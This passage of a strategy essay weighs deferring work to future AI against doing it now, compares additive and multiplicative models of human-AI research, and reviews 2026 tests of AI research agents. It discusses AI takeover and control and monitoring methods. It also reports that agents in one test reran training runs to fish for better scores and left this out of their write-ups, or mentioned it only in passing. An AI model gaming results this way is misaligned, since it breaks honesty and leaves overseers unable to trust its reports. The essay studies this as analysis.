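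### The argument for leaving everything but alignment

Some people who expect superintelligence take deferral much further and would leave every problem except alignment to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the argument in order to answer it. They describe the outlook behind it as common, and cite essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Its steps are:

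1. Many of the other problems, such as how to govern space or treat digital minds, will arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and preparation for those problems will have been useless.
3. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems.
4. In both cases, preparing for them now makes almost no difference, so people should work on alignment and leave the rest.

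If people do two years of work now that a superintelligence could later do in minutes or hours, they save only those minutes or hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work, such as searching by hand for new drugs, should wait for this reason. They would also put off most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that shapes human preferences, since they expect both to come late. They still want at least a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, in case they affect other problems sooner.

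Drug discovery, like most fields, includes some work that can wait for faster systems and some that should start now. Searching for a molecule is mostly thinking, but testing it in patients takes time however fast the AI thinks. Someone who wants better medicines in ten years might leave the search to AI and meanwhile prepare hospitals to run more trials.

The argument assumes without support that superintelligence will arrive while there is still time to solve the other problems, and that the people who control it will ask it for solutions and follow its advice. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies address one of these two assumptions.

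### Problems that come early and opportunities that close

AI may be able to distort public debate before it is good enough to help govern the systems that distort it. A small group could also use AI to seize power early, taking over a country or an AI company with systems well short of superintelligence. If it succeeded, nobody else could ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI taking over alone, since a takeover would be easier for AI systems with help from people who already have some power.

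This is the hardest reply for people who favor deferring the work to answer, because even a very capable superintelligence could not prevent damage that happened before it existed.

Sometimes people can postpone the problem itself. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. They could then wait for better advice before deciding how to share out other stars. Where postponing is possible, it seems to save much more human time than it takes, though somebody still has to negotiate and enforce the agreement.

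Governments are making some decisions now that may last. They are setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, citing a United Nations paper on a planned space conference. They noted that the last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years. They suggest rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules more easily because they would impose no burden today.

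The Outer Space Treaty shows that early rules can last for decades, but not that they will still hold when they start to matter. For most of the treaty's life, hardly anyone could have mined an asteroid or claimed territory on another planet, so governments gave up little by keeping to it. The treaty may not survive once breaking it becomes profitable.

Lags are another reason to start early, because starting a year sooner on work that has them saves a full year, as in the table. Treaties and appointments to high office take years, and the people in charge may not have time to learn what they need to know during an intelligence explosion.

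### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

One opportunity to make a fair agreement closes once people know who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China racing to build superintelligence. Before the race is over, both could promise that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Afterwards, the winner has no reason to make that promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this opportunity a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls' idea that people would choose fair rules if they did not know what place in society they would have.

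A country that thinks it has a 20% chance of winning can choose between a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources and a 20% chance of controlling everything. Its average share is the same either way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would prefer the guarantee, because the first part of an enormous fortune is worth more than the last part.

Suppose each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. The first tenth is then worth about six times as much as the last tenth. The weaker country, which has a 20% chance of winning, values the race at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and a guaranteed 20% at √0.2, or about 0.45. The stronger country, which has an 80% chance, values the race at 0.8 and a guaranteed 80% at √0.8, or about 0.89, so both countries do better with the deal.

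Both countries would even accept somewhat worse terms. The weaker country would settle for anything above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2, and the stronger one for anything above 64%, since √0.64 = 0.8. That leaves 32% to bargain over. The next table repeats the calculation as the likely winner becomes clearer.

| Stronger country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker country would accept | Left to bargain over |
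|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The square root is only an example, and any similar assumption gives the same pattern. A deal can benefit both countries even when they know their chances and one is clearly ahead. But the range of deals both would accept shrinks long before the race ends, so negotiators who wait until the odds are clear have already lost most of it.

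A similar chance exists within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power.

The bargain has two serious weaknesses. First, it relies on governments preferring a certain share to a gamble. A government that wants above all to dominate its rival gains little from a guaranteed 20%, and its rival may gain little from a guaranteed 80%. Second, the winner could break its promise, and the loser could do little to a country with superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging, but they hope that AI could help. If it can, part of the work on this bargain can wait. Governments would need to reach a political understanding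 early, but AI systems might later design better ways to enforce it, as long as they do so before the winner is known.

### Making AI help arrive sooner

People can also make AI useful for a problem sooner by collecting good data, writing precise questions, or building the software that lets a model work on a particular subject. If this preparation made an AI system useful for the ten-year task after 18 months instead of two years, the task would finish after 1.7 years instead of 2.2. Preparing would save six months, while spending the time on the task itself would save two weeks. Any preparation that makes AI useful more than two weeks sooner is better than an early start by hand, and the same preparation may speed up several tasks at once.

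Nobody has measured how much sooner such preparation makes AI help available, and for some subjects it may make no difference. The clearest opportunities are where a capable system exists but the people who need it cannot use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Changing procurement rules and proving that a system is secure take calendar time, and an official may need even longer to learn when to trust it.

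Even an official with excellent AI advice may ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments could already consult impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty or because they know them. They therefore also want early work on who has access to advanced AI and on whether it flatters its users or challenges them. The argument for deferral overlooks the need for this work because it assumes that people will use superintelligence to solve any problem it can solve.

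Some ways of getting AI help sooner would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, which conflicts with the purpose of a delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse support earlier help only if it does not increase other catastrophic risks. Better data for one field or permission to use an existing model will usually meet that condition more easily than a more capable general model.

### How sure to be before postponing

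The 2026 forum post *Which questions can't we punt?* takes postponement further than MacAskill and Moorhouse, at least for research on AI strategy. It advises researchers to assume that a question about a later stage of AI can wait unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise, and to concentrate on the period until the capacity for strategy research is a hundred times today's. The post's guess is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. The questions to postpone include much of space governance, AI welfare and even the alignment of superintelligence, the one task reserved for people in the earlier argument.

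The post makes exceptions for risks from nearer-term systems, decisions that will be hard to reverse, and basic concepts that AI may be slow to improve. It also recommends a little work on the postponed questions, in case postponing them is a mistake. Given these exceptions, the disagreement over space is smaller than it first appears. The post would postpone dividing up the galaxies, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly want a few early rules while diplomats are discussing new ones.

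A commenter objected that nobody can be so sure AI help will come. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will add almost nothing. The work that humans do on the question now keeps its full value if the AI help doesn't come and less than 1% of it if it does, so on average it keeps about half. If the chance of AI help is 90%, it keeps about a tenth.

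These are large reductions, but some topics are so much more important than others that they could still deserve priority. The commenter also considered how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming that the value of another hour on a question is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it. A question with a 50% chance of AI help should then get half as much work as an equally important question with none, and a question with a 90% chance should still get a tenth as much.

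In reply, a co-author of the post accepted the arithmetic but thought a probability above 90% would often be reasonable. Before the industrial revolution, people could have safely predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The commenter answered that the help might fail to arrive because outsiders might not have access to the best AI systems, people might need an answer early so that others could get used to it, or AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy.

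The commenter's caution seems justified for most policy questions, because an answer that exists only inside an AI company does not help a parliament. The author's confidence is more reasonable for theoretical questions that nobody has to act on for decades. Both agreed that people working on a question that can wait should usually plan for getting no help from AI, since that is the case in which their work would make a difference.

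People who postpone work need to know when to stop waiting. In an interview reproduced in *Superintelligence 29*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be hundreds of years away and did not see how to work on it productively. A member of the reading group replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, but the point at which safety research becomes practical might not be obvious and might come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers. People could use such a trigger to decide when to begin short tasks, but it would come too late for anything with a lag of several years.

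### If superintelligence cannot be aligned

Many replies to the argument for deferral assume that people will still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not show that anyone will be able to align it. If an AI takeover is the most likely outcome, laws for space settlement or digital minds will probably never matter.

This is a strong objection to some of their priorities, and it supports spending more of the available time on alignment or on preventing anyone from building superintelligence. It does not support leaving those priorities to aligned superintelligence, because that plan also requires alignment to succeed.

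The size of the shift depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose that preparing for some other problem is useful only if AI does not take over. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, that preparation keeps 90% of its value. If the chance is 90%, it keeps only 10%, which is nine times less. Suppose also that an hour of work against takeover removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases. That hour is then worth nine times as much at the higher risk, so the relative value of the two kinds of work changes by a factor of 81.

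People who disagree widely about the risk of takeover will disagree about priorities even if they agree about lags and speed. But a high risk does not by itself make alignment research the best choice, because the research also needs some chance of working. Someone who believes alignment is impossible in principle should spend no time on it and try to extend the delay instead.

Some of the replies are convincing even on a pessimistic view. People could use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, so preventing that does not depend on aligning superintelligence. Slow work on institutions is worth starting early because institutions would have to run a long delay. Getting more use out of existing systems could help, although building more powerful ones sooner would make things worse.

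If nobody can align superintelligence, the winner of a race between the United States and China would have nothing to share, and both countries would do better to agree not to build it. If they only suspect this, a promise to share could still help by giving each less reason to race. Rules for settling other stars would also lose nearly all their value if alignment is impossible. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 90% likely has good reason not to work on them unless a small effort now could secure them.

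## Whether human understanding adds to machine work or multiplies it

The case for leaving work to faster systems counted only the research a person produces in two years of working by hand. But that person also comes to understand the problem, and may later get far more out of an AI system than a newcomer would. If so, those two years are worth more than the two weeks at which they were valued.

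Gietelink Oldenziel drew this distinction in a short 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI systems do more, and all that matters is whether the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, people become something like supervisors of AI graduate students, and the amount of useful research depends on how well they direct the work and judge the results.

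### What the two models imply

The post contains no equations, but simple ones make the difference easier to see. Write H for human effort, M for machine effort and R for the research they produce. The additive model is

R = H + M

and one version of the multiplicative model is

R = H^a × M^(1−a)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the human part matters. Redwood Research's formula for labour and computing power has the same shape. Both equations are illustrations, and the value *a* = 0.5 used below is only a convenient choice.

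Take H = 100 and M = 10,000. In the additive model the total is 10,100, and a 10% rise in human effort lifts it to 10,110, a gain of 0.1%. In the multiplicative model the total is 1,000, and the same rise lifts it to about 1,049, a gain of 4.9%. (The two totals are on different scales, so only the percentages can be compared.)

The gap widens as machine effort (M) grows. In the additive model, one more unit of human effort always adds one unit of research. In the multiplicative model, it adds about 5 units when M is 10,000 and about 50 when M is a million. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that experience people gain now will be worth ten times as much during crunch time. In the multiplicative model, that would take a hundredfold increase in machine effort.

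The gain in output depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 0.1, the 10% rise in human effort adds only 1% to output, which is close to the additive result for practical purposes. If *a* is 0.9, the same rise adds 9%.

Someone who believes the additive model should do little research by hand, and instead prepare to get safe work out of later systems or campaign for a delay. According to the post, many advocates of a pause seem to rely on this model without saying so, because buying time is most attractive if research will go faster later. The multiplicative model favours learning a field thoroughly now and pursuing ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is unlikely to make obsolete.

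Even in the multiplicative model, an early start is not always worthwhile, because the value of expertise depends on how much work is left to direct. In the earlier example, an AI system will be able to do a ten-year task 50 times faster in two years' time. If two years of work by hand make someone 50% better at directing AI work on the task, joint output rises by 22% with *a* = 0.5. The AI system then finishes the remaining work in about 48 days instead of 58, so the extra understanding saves about ten days. But if the same person goes on to direct AI work on related problems for three years, 22% more output is worth about eight extra months of work.

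### When people can check only part of the work

Both formulas assume that more machine effort always helps. A third model drops this assumption:

R = the smaller of M and C

Here C is the amount of machine output that people can check, and unchecked output counts as zero. Suppose each unit of human effort can check 20 units of machine output. With H = 100, people can check 2,000 units, and the other 8,000 go unused. The table compares the three models from this starting point.

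| Change | Additive | Multiplicative, a = 0.5 | Checking limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more human effort | 0.1% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 10% more machine effort | 9.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Each person checks twice as much | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If this model is right, people should train more checkers and make machine output easier to check. Paying for more machine work would only add to the backlog of unchecked output. Once people can check everything the machines produce, extra checkers would have nothing to do, and it would be better to pay for more machine work.

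The model undervalues some kinds of work, such as a list of ideas, which can be useful even if half of them are wrong. It overvalues others, such as an unchecked claim that a system is safe, which can be worse than no claim at all. A commenter under Gietelink Oldenziel's post described language models as multiplying competence, and warned that some people's competence is negative. This person found language models useful only for subjects the commenter almost knew already, because several convincing wrong answers usually came before the right one.

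### Expertise or better oversight

Another commenter agreed that human supervision would be the bottleneck but disagreed about the remedy. If you want AI systems to solve a problem you care about, you could study the problem so that you can later supervise the work as an expert. Or you could work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not otherwise keep up with. The commenter's examples include monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity, control techniques, formal proof, and debates between AI systems.

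The commenter expected better oversight to help more than expertise would. A shortage of expert supervisors would not last long, but developers might be unable to use their most capable systems at all if they had no safe way to do so. Better oversight would also help with everyone's problems, while expertise helps mainly with the problem the expert works on.

The reply to this was that "safely" has no agreed meaning. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 99% to 0.0001%, so nobody can show that a new monitoring method makes it possible to use a stronger model at the same risk. Finding out would take the kind of fundamental research that the commenter wanted to put second. The commenter answered that the relevant risk is only that a particular model, used in a particular way, causes a particular disaster. A safety team can at least say whether it is equally worried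 about two plans.

That answer seems good enough for day-to-day decisions, since organisations routinely compare risks they cannot measure. But the case for oversight has another weakness, which the exchange does not address. Monitoring for sabotage does not show whether the research is worth doing, so an AI system could work honestly for months on the wrong question without setting off an alarm. Whether this is a real danger depends on how good the systems' own judgement is, which several groups tested in 2026.

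### How well AI systems judge proposals

The most direct test is Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, published in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone, then revising their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

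Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the other eighteen models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Even the 60% could be luck. With only 92 pairs, the best of nineteen people tossing coins would score close to 60% on average. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence against pure luck. But later models in the same test, such as Opus 5, scored within the range of chance.

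Some of the errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt.

The 77% figure makes the human scores look more impressive than they are. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. In 17% of the disagreements the team analysed, a researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave. A commenter on the forum announcement of *TASTE* worked out that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal,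 including discussion. The models wrote little before answering and could not search the web, so the commenter thought the test understated what both the researchers and the models could do.

TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong, so a model that disagreed with all ten of them might have been picking the better experiments. But the test does show that people cannot yet rely on a model to sort proposals the way they would themselves. It also suggests that ten minutes of an expert's attention would not multiply the value of machine work by very much.

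### Agents in charge of their own research

Choosing between short proposals is a small part of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects. It used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for experiments, and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

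They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. This surprised the collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' early ideas were also good and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the work that followed had problems. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called the jump from a few failed signals to a general conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one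 project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result. Oversight alone would miss this case, because the agents were honest and the research was still poor.

In this test, people supplied the question and then almost no judgement until the end, which is the important feature for comparing the three models. The additive model predicts that six days of capable machine work should keep about its full value without that judgement. The multiplicative model predicts very little value, which roughly matches the result, apart from a few minor findings that the reviewers thought interesting. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The test also doesn't show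 whether the paper would have been acceptable if the original authors had spent an hour with the agent on the second day, which is the case that matters most for planning. If that hour had made the paper acceptable, it would be much better evidence for the multiplicative model than the failure of agents working alone.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a more measurable target. Agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen the paper on that method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring that its method made training much slower. Fable 5 did not improve performance.

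Unlike the agents in the NeurIPS test, these agents misled their readers. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. A monitor reading the models' reasoning could have caught this, but that would not have made either method work.

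Owen and Bye also report on two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the known method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. This suggests that AI systems can still fail to carry out a known idea, and that people can't yet supply only the judgement and leave all the execution to them. The latest models also fall short on ordinary office work. In November, Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

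A much larger experiment found a similar weakness in agents that could talk to one another. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that each produced a study over twelve weeks. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and study designs. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. A new method, concept or problem appeared in 20% of the agents' studies, compared with 89% of the human papers.

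### More agent hours inside the companies

People and agents work together every day at AI companies, so the companies' records should offer some evidence of how their work combines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers rarely give agents high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

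The Russian technology site iXBT gives further details of the November report in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents' working time per researcher workday rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions came from pre-training, where researchers developed some solutions with an agent, and one researcher said the agent had suggested important ideas.

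If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the additive model would predict a rise in output per researcher from 1.5 to 6.7, or about 4.5-fold. The multiplicative model with *a* = 0.5 would predict a 3.4-fold rise. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on one index of capability, compared with 14 for the industry trend since late 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a higher figure for Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes as roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

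We can't tell from these numbers whether human understanding adds to machine work or multiplies it. Much of the agent time is very recent, so its effect on finished AI models will come later. Research also needs computing power, so Amdahl's law would limit the overall gain even if agents were excellent. The numbers do show that agent hours should not be taken at face value.

### What it costs to check

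The agents in the NeurIPS test could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal problems among dozens of small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The reviewer's quality is also hard to judge, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

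Running the work may be a more reliable way to review it than reading it. According to Times Higher Education, those of the 936 agents that ran each other's code and data found flaws that AI reviewers reading only the text had missed. Such checks use machine time, which is plentiful during a delay.

Checking AI research still takes people a lot of time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the NeurIPS test by members of its team, reports that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. They wanted to explain the failures and not just grade the papers, so routine checking should take less time. Still, someone working 2,000 hours a year could repeat that analysis only about twenty times. For shorter tasks, too, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work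 which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Such a queue could form in software security. Suppose AI systems report 5,000 flaws to the maintainers of a set of programs, and after a few months the maintainers have fixed 200 of them, or 4%.

Some of the gap would be only delay, since a flaw reported last week may be fixed next month. Checking is also only part of what maintainers do. They have to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it matters, repair it without breaking anything else, and release a new version. AI systems can write the repair, but then somebody has to check it. The third model describes this situation well if C stands for everything maintainers must do to turn a report into a fix. Finding twice as many flaws next month would do little for users' safety unless the maintainers also got help.

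### Proofs that a computer can check

For some kinds of work, formal proof can remove the wait for human review. Someone first states, in a precise logical language, a property that a program should have. An AI system then writes a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules of logic. The checker tests only the logic, so a dishonest system gains nothing by writing persuasively. People do not need to read the proof, however long it is, or trust the system that wrote it.

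The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labour it takes. Experts needed 20 person-years to prove the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI systems write such proofs, people no longer have to do most of that work. Attempting a proof can also reveal bugs, because it is impossible to prove that software has a property it lacks.

People must still judge whether the proof establishes the right property. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The person should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and no proof checker will detect that omission.

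A statement about real software can need even more careful reading. Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs, and it does not rule out wrong answers. These limits may be reasonable, but someone has to know the software well enough to judge whether they are.

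If reading and testing a statement took one day, the statements for 100 libraries would take one person a little under half a working year. That is a lot of work, but it is tiny compared with writing or reading the proofs. In the third model, formal proof increases how much output a person can check in an hour, perhaps by a very large factor. People spend their remaining hours on judgement, where understanding matters most.

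Most alignment questions have no precise statement to prove. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives the example of "deceptive alignment", which researchers would need to define well enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. He thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at this step. AI systems can suggest twenty definitions, but in his view people still have to recognise the one that captures what researchers are worried about. In March 2026, he expected AI to perhaps double the speed of this work over the next eighteen months, with no sudden jump.

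### Which tasks each model describes

The additive model fits tasks where success is easy to measure reliably. If the goal is to make a program run faster, you can time it, and it makes little difference who had the idea. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of their own time to speed up a training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. People who expect models to keep improving at this rate should not spend much of a delay on such tasks. But the measure has to be the right one. On one well-defined alignment task, Claude agents scored 0.97 where two researchers had scored 0.23, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports no significant gain when Anthropic tried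 the method on a production model.

The multiplicative model fits choosing a question, noticing that an approach has failed, and deciding what a result means. Agents did badly at all of these when they worked alone. Africa draws the practical conclusion that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets cheaper. He would stop funding people mainly to implement experiments and put the money into researchers with good judgement and the tools to support them, although he has low confidence in the advice to hire many of them. (He also graded one of the two NeurIPS test papers, so his view and that result are not fully independent.)

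The checking limit applies wherever someone has to rely on a result and take responsibility for it, such as when a maintainer accepts a repair or a developer decides that a model is safe to release. In these cases, it makes sense to have the machines produce less work, in a form that is easy to check.

Most projects contain all three kinds of task, and people can sometimes move a task from one kind to another. The commenter who favoured oversight thought that one thing worth doing before crunch time was to work on problems that are hard to accelerate but could become easy to accelerate after a few years of hard thinking. For example, writing a precise definition of a vague safety property is slow and depends on human judgement, but afterwards any number of AI systems can work on the proof. If human understanding does multiply machine work, it probably has the largest effect in tasks like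 this.

Nobody knows how large *a* is for research. METR's pilot varied the AI model and kept the human hours fixed. To estimate *a*, someone would instead have to give the same AI system to experts and novices working on an open-ended problem. Any estimate may soon be out of date. A pre-training researcher at OpenAI quoted in the iXBT article was confident of judging ideas better than the agents, but not at all sure that this would last. Someone who starts three years of training now to supervise AI research is betting that this advantage will last.

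## Alignment research: what to advance by hand

Some alignment research is easy to hand to AI systems. An agent can train a small model to flatter its users less, test whether that worked, and try again an hour later. Theoretical work, such as defining deception, is harder to hand over because no test can show whether a new definition is the right one.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safety research by the stage at which it helps: assessing a system's risks, developing it, and controlling it after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference behind the document, and its list helps researchers avoid overlooking a topic. Someone deciding what to do by hand during a delay needs to sort the research by how much AI can speed up each kind of work. That depends mostly on how researchers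 can tell whether the work has succeeded.

| Kind of work | Example | How researchers tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable experiments | Training a model to flatter users less | The score on a test |
| Tools and test sets | Building that test | The code runs, but people must judge whether the test measures the right thing |
| Oversight methods | A monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage | It catches misbehaviour that researchers planted, which may differ from the real kind |
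| Concepts and theory | Defining deceptive alignment | Experts think about it, and often disagree |

People can easily underrate test-building because AI can write most of the code. Song and colleagues point out that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple design choices. An agent may raise the score on a badly designed test without improving anything else.

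### A rule in three parts

In the discussion under *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, the commenter who preferred better oversight to more expertise proposed a rule for what people should work on before crunch time:

1. Problems that people must solve before anyone can safely and usefully speed up research with AI, which mainly means oversight.
2. Problems that AI will not speed up much, such as very conceptual questions and policy.
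3. Problems that are hard to speed up now, but that a few years of hard work could turn into something AI can do quickly.

The commenter gives the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as an example of the third part. The center is a nonprofit that tries to turn questions about how a neural network will behave into well-defined mathematical ones.

The rule leaves out measurable experiments altogether, since those are the work people can most safely leave to AI.

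A conversion of this kind can be well worth attempting even if it will probably fail. Suppose a problem would take people 20 years, and AI would speed up the work only 1.5 times, cutting it to about 13.3 years. Suppose also that three years of work by hand could put the remaining 17 years of work into a form that AI does 50 times faster. The whole problem would then take 3 + 17/50 = 3.34 years, about ten years less. Even if a failed attempt wastes all three years, the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above about 23%. But it has to finish within the delay, or at least before people need the answer.

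### Which fields speed up first

The rule is only as good as people's guesses about what AI will speed up. In January 2026, Wehner, an AI safety researcher, tried to make those guesses explicit. He asked in what order ten fields of machine learning research, five in safety and five in capabilities, would reach a tenfold speedup, meaning ten years of progress in one year.

He scored every field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning AI could speed the field up more easily, and took a weighted average. He gave the most weight, 2.5 each, to how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how far labour rather than computing power limits progress. Reliance on engineering rather than insight had a weight of 1.5, and short tasks a weight of 1. Commercial incentives, the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI, and the amount of data to learn from counted for less.

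To set the scores, Wehner skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about the daily work in each field. He then averaged his ratings with those of three chatbots, giving his own more weight. The table shows the overall scores and the two factors with the most weight.

| Field | Clear feedback | Limited by labour, not computing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
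| Training and running models efficiently | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Producing training data | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability tests (safety) | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control (safety) | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (safety) | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (safety) | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
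| Alignment theory (safety) | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so Wehner expects most capability fields to reach the tenfold speedup before safety fields do. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, is the exception because it needs so much computing power.

His figures also break down the 1.24-point gap. Clearer feedback puts capability research 1.18 points ahead, its greater need for computing power reduces that lead by 1.05, and the other five factors add 1.11. If safety research had equally clear feedback, its average would rise to 6.39 and the gap would almost vanish. That is a strong reason to spend human time on better tests, and Wehner recommends turning more safety problems into ones with a score. If computing power had twice the weight, the gap would shrink to about 0.15, so a delay that restricts computing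 power might hold back capability research more than safety research.

Wehner asks readers to treat these results as tentative. He spent about a week on the work and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. He left out how much of each field's work can be done in parallel, where people slow the process down, and what happens when researchers change fields. A general advance in AI could also speed up every field at nearly the same time. The scores rank the fields but don't give dates, so the gap could mean a few months or several years. Alignment theory also gets a single score, which may already be too low for the part that consists of proving precise statements, because AI systems have become much better at mathematics since January.

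### How one researcher's estimate fell

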